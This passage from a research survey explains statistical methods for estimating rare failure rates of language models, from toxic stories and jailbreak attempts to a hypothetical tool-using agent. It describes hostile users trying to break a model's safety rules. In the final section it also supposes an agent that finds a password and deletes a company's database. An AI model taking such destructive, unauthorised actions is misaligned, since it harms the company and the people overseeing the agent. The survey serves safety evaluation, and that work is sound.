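Only the last method's estimates varied less than plain Monte Carlo estimates would have, and the reduction was about what doubling the number of samples would achieve. The averages are too uncertain to distinguish the methods, because they cover just 40 repetitions and the reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories.

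Splitting had a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changed after sampling. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the stored samples to estimate the new failure probability, which was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Splitting gave estimates of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. Twisted sampling and steering both gave about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, because their samples were concentrated on the original failures.

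Yang and colleagues tried a version of twisted sampling that looked two tokens ahead instead of learning a twist function. Over ten token events, it was slightly less efficient than plain Monte Carlo because repeated copying left too few distinct texts. They did not test the learned version, which must be trained on examples of the failure when the outcome is yes or no.

### Rewriting the end of a text

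Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each move is a shooting move, with the model writing the new ending. The model's probabilities then cancel from the acceptance rule. For texts of equal length, the chance of accepting the new one is

min(1, exp[β × (new score − old score)])

Larger values of β favour more extreme texts. Running the chain at several values of β and combining the samples, much as bridge sampling does, recovers the probability of each score under the original model. The basic method needs only finished texts, so it could work through a commercial interface that does not reveal token probabilities.

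Dorman and colleagues estimated how often an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories writes 100 tokens that are very hard to read. The chain reached difficulty scores far beyond any in 4.2 million plain samples, while generating a similar total number of tokens. In the extreme tail, doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by almost their full value, so the tail estimates are probably accurate to within an order of magnitude. Many of the extreme texts were a single syllable repeated dozens of times, to which the model assigned fairly high probability.

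Yang and colleagues then ran this method on five token events, giving it 38% more computing time than their own method. It estimated 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ for an event with a true probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, and 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ for an event with a true probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. It never produced the other three events, whose probabilities ranged from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. They used the same values of β for all five events, so tuning β might improve these results.

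### Failure rates across many prompts

The methods so far fix the prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead treat the prompt as random and have the model always pick its most likely next token. They estimate how often that token is a particular one. Yang and colleagues describe Wu and Hilton's proposal distributions as searching over prompts using gradients and Markov chain moves. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) address the same kind of event with adaptive multilevel splitting, using gradients to vary the copied prompts.

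In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues study how a model behaves when it receives far more prompts than anyone can test. As Liu and colleagues explain, Jones's team estimates the probability of a bad output for each of many test prompts, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to the worst prompt in a much larger set. The team applied this method to Anthropic's Claude models. They used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of a bad output, because estimating the latter by sampling outputs would have taken too long.

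Angell and colleagues replace this stand-in with their own estimates. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ

If one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above 1%, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. Estimates from 30% of the 7,725 rephrased requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. However, the split was random, so both parts contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, while real users could ask about something entirely different.

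Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate the failure rate for a whole population of users, of whom a chosen fraction are trying to break the model's safety rules. Their score comes from the internal activations of a safety classifier and measures how close a conversation is to known violations. Subset simulation then estimates the probability of a region with high scores, and a correction converts it:

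P(violation) = P(region) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of the region that consists of real violations, and recall is the share of violations that lie in the region. If the region has probability 0.002, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.8, the estimate is 0.002 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.0015. When at least one user in a thousand was hostile, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the true accuracy is unknown. The correction also requires labelled violations from the population being tested, which limits it to failures that have already occurred.

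### From short texts to agents with tools

None of these experiments measured the failure rate of an agent that uses tools to carry out a task. Yang and colleagues have such agents in mind, but their longest outputs were 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason at length first, and left longer conversations to future work.

Long outputs are the main obstacle for importance sampling, because small mismatches between the altered copy and the original model compound over the thousands of tokens an agent may write during a task. A tester could use the altered copy only when the agent is about to make a consequential tool call, much as Feng and colleagues altered driving tests only at dangerous moments.

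The probabilities of tool and user responses cancel from the importance weight, as a simulator's dynamics do, but the responses still have to be realistic. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user with another model, which would make the estimate depend again on an assumed nominal model and its uncertainty.

Splitting avoids the long product of ratios, but for an agent with tools it needs the environment snapshots described earlier. Intermediate steps towards a failure could serve as levels. Suppose an agent can delete a company's database only by finding it, then obtaining the password, then issuing the command. If each step has a probability of 1 in 50 given the previous one, the failure probability is 8 × 10⁻⁶. By the approximate formula for fixed levels, splitting would need about 44,000 partial runs for a relative error of 10%, compared with 12.5 million plain runs. At a minute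 per run, that is at most a month of computing instead of 24 years. If the agent could also delete the database through a backup tool that needs no password, these levels would miss that route and the estimate would be too low.
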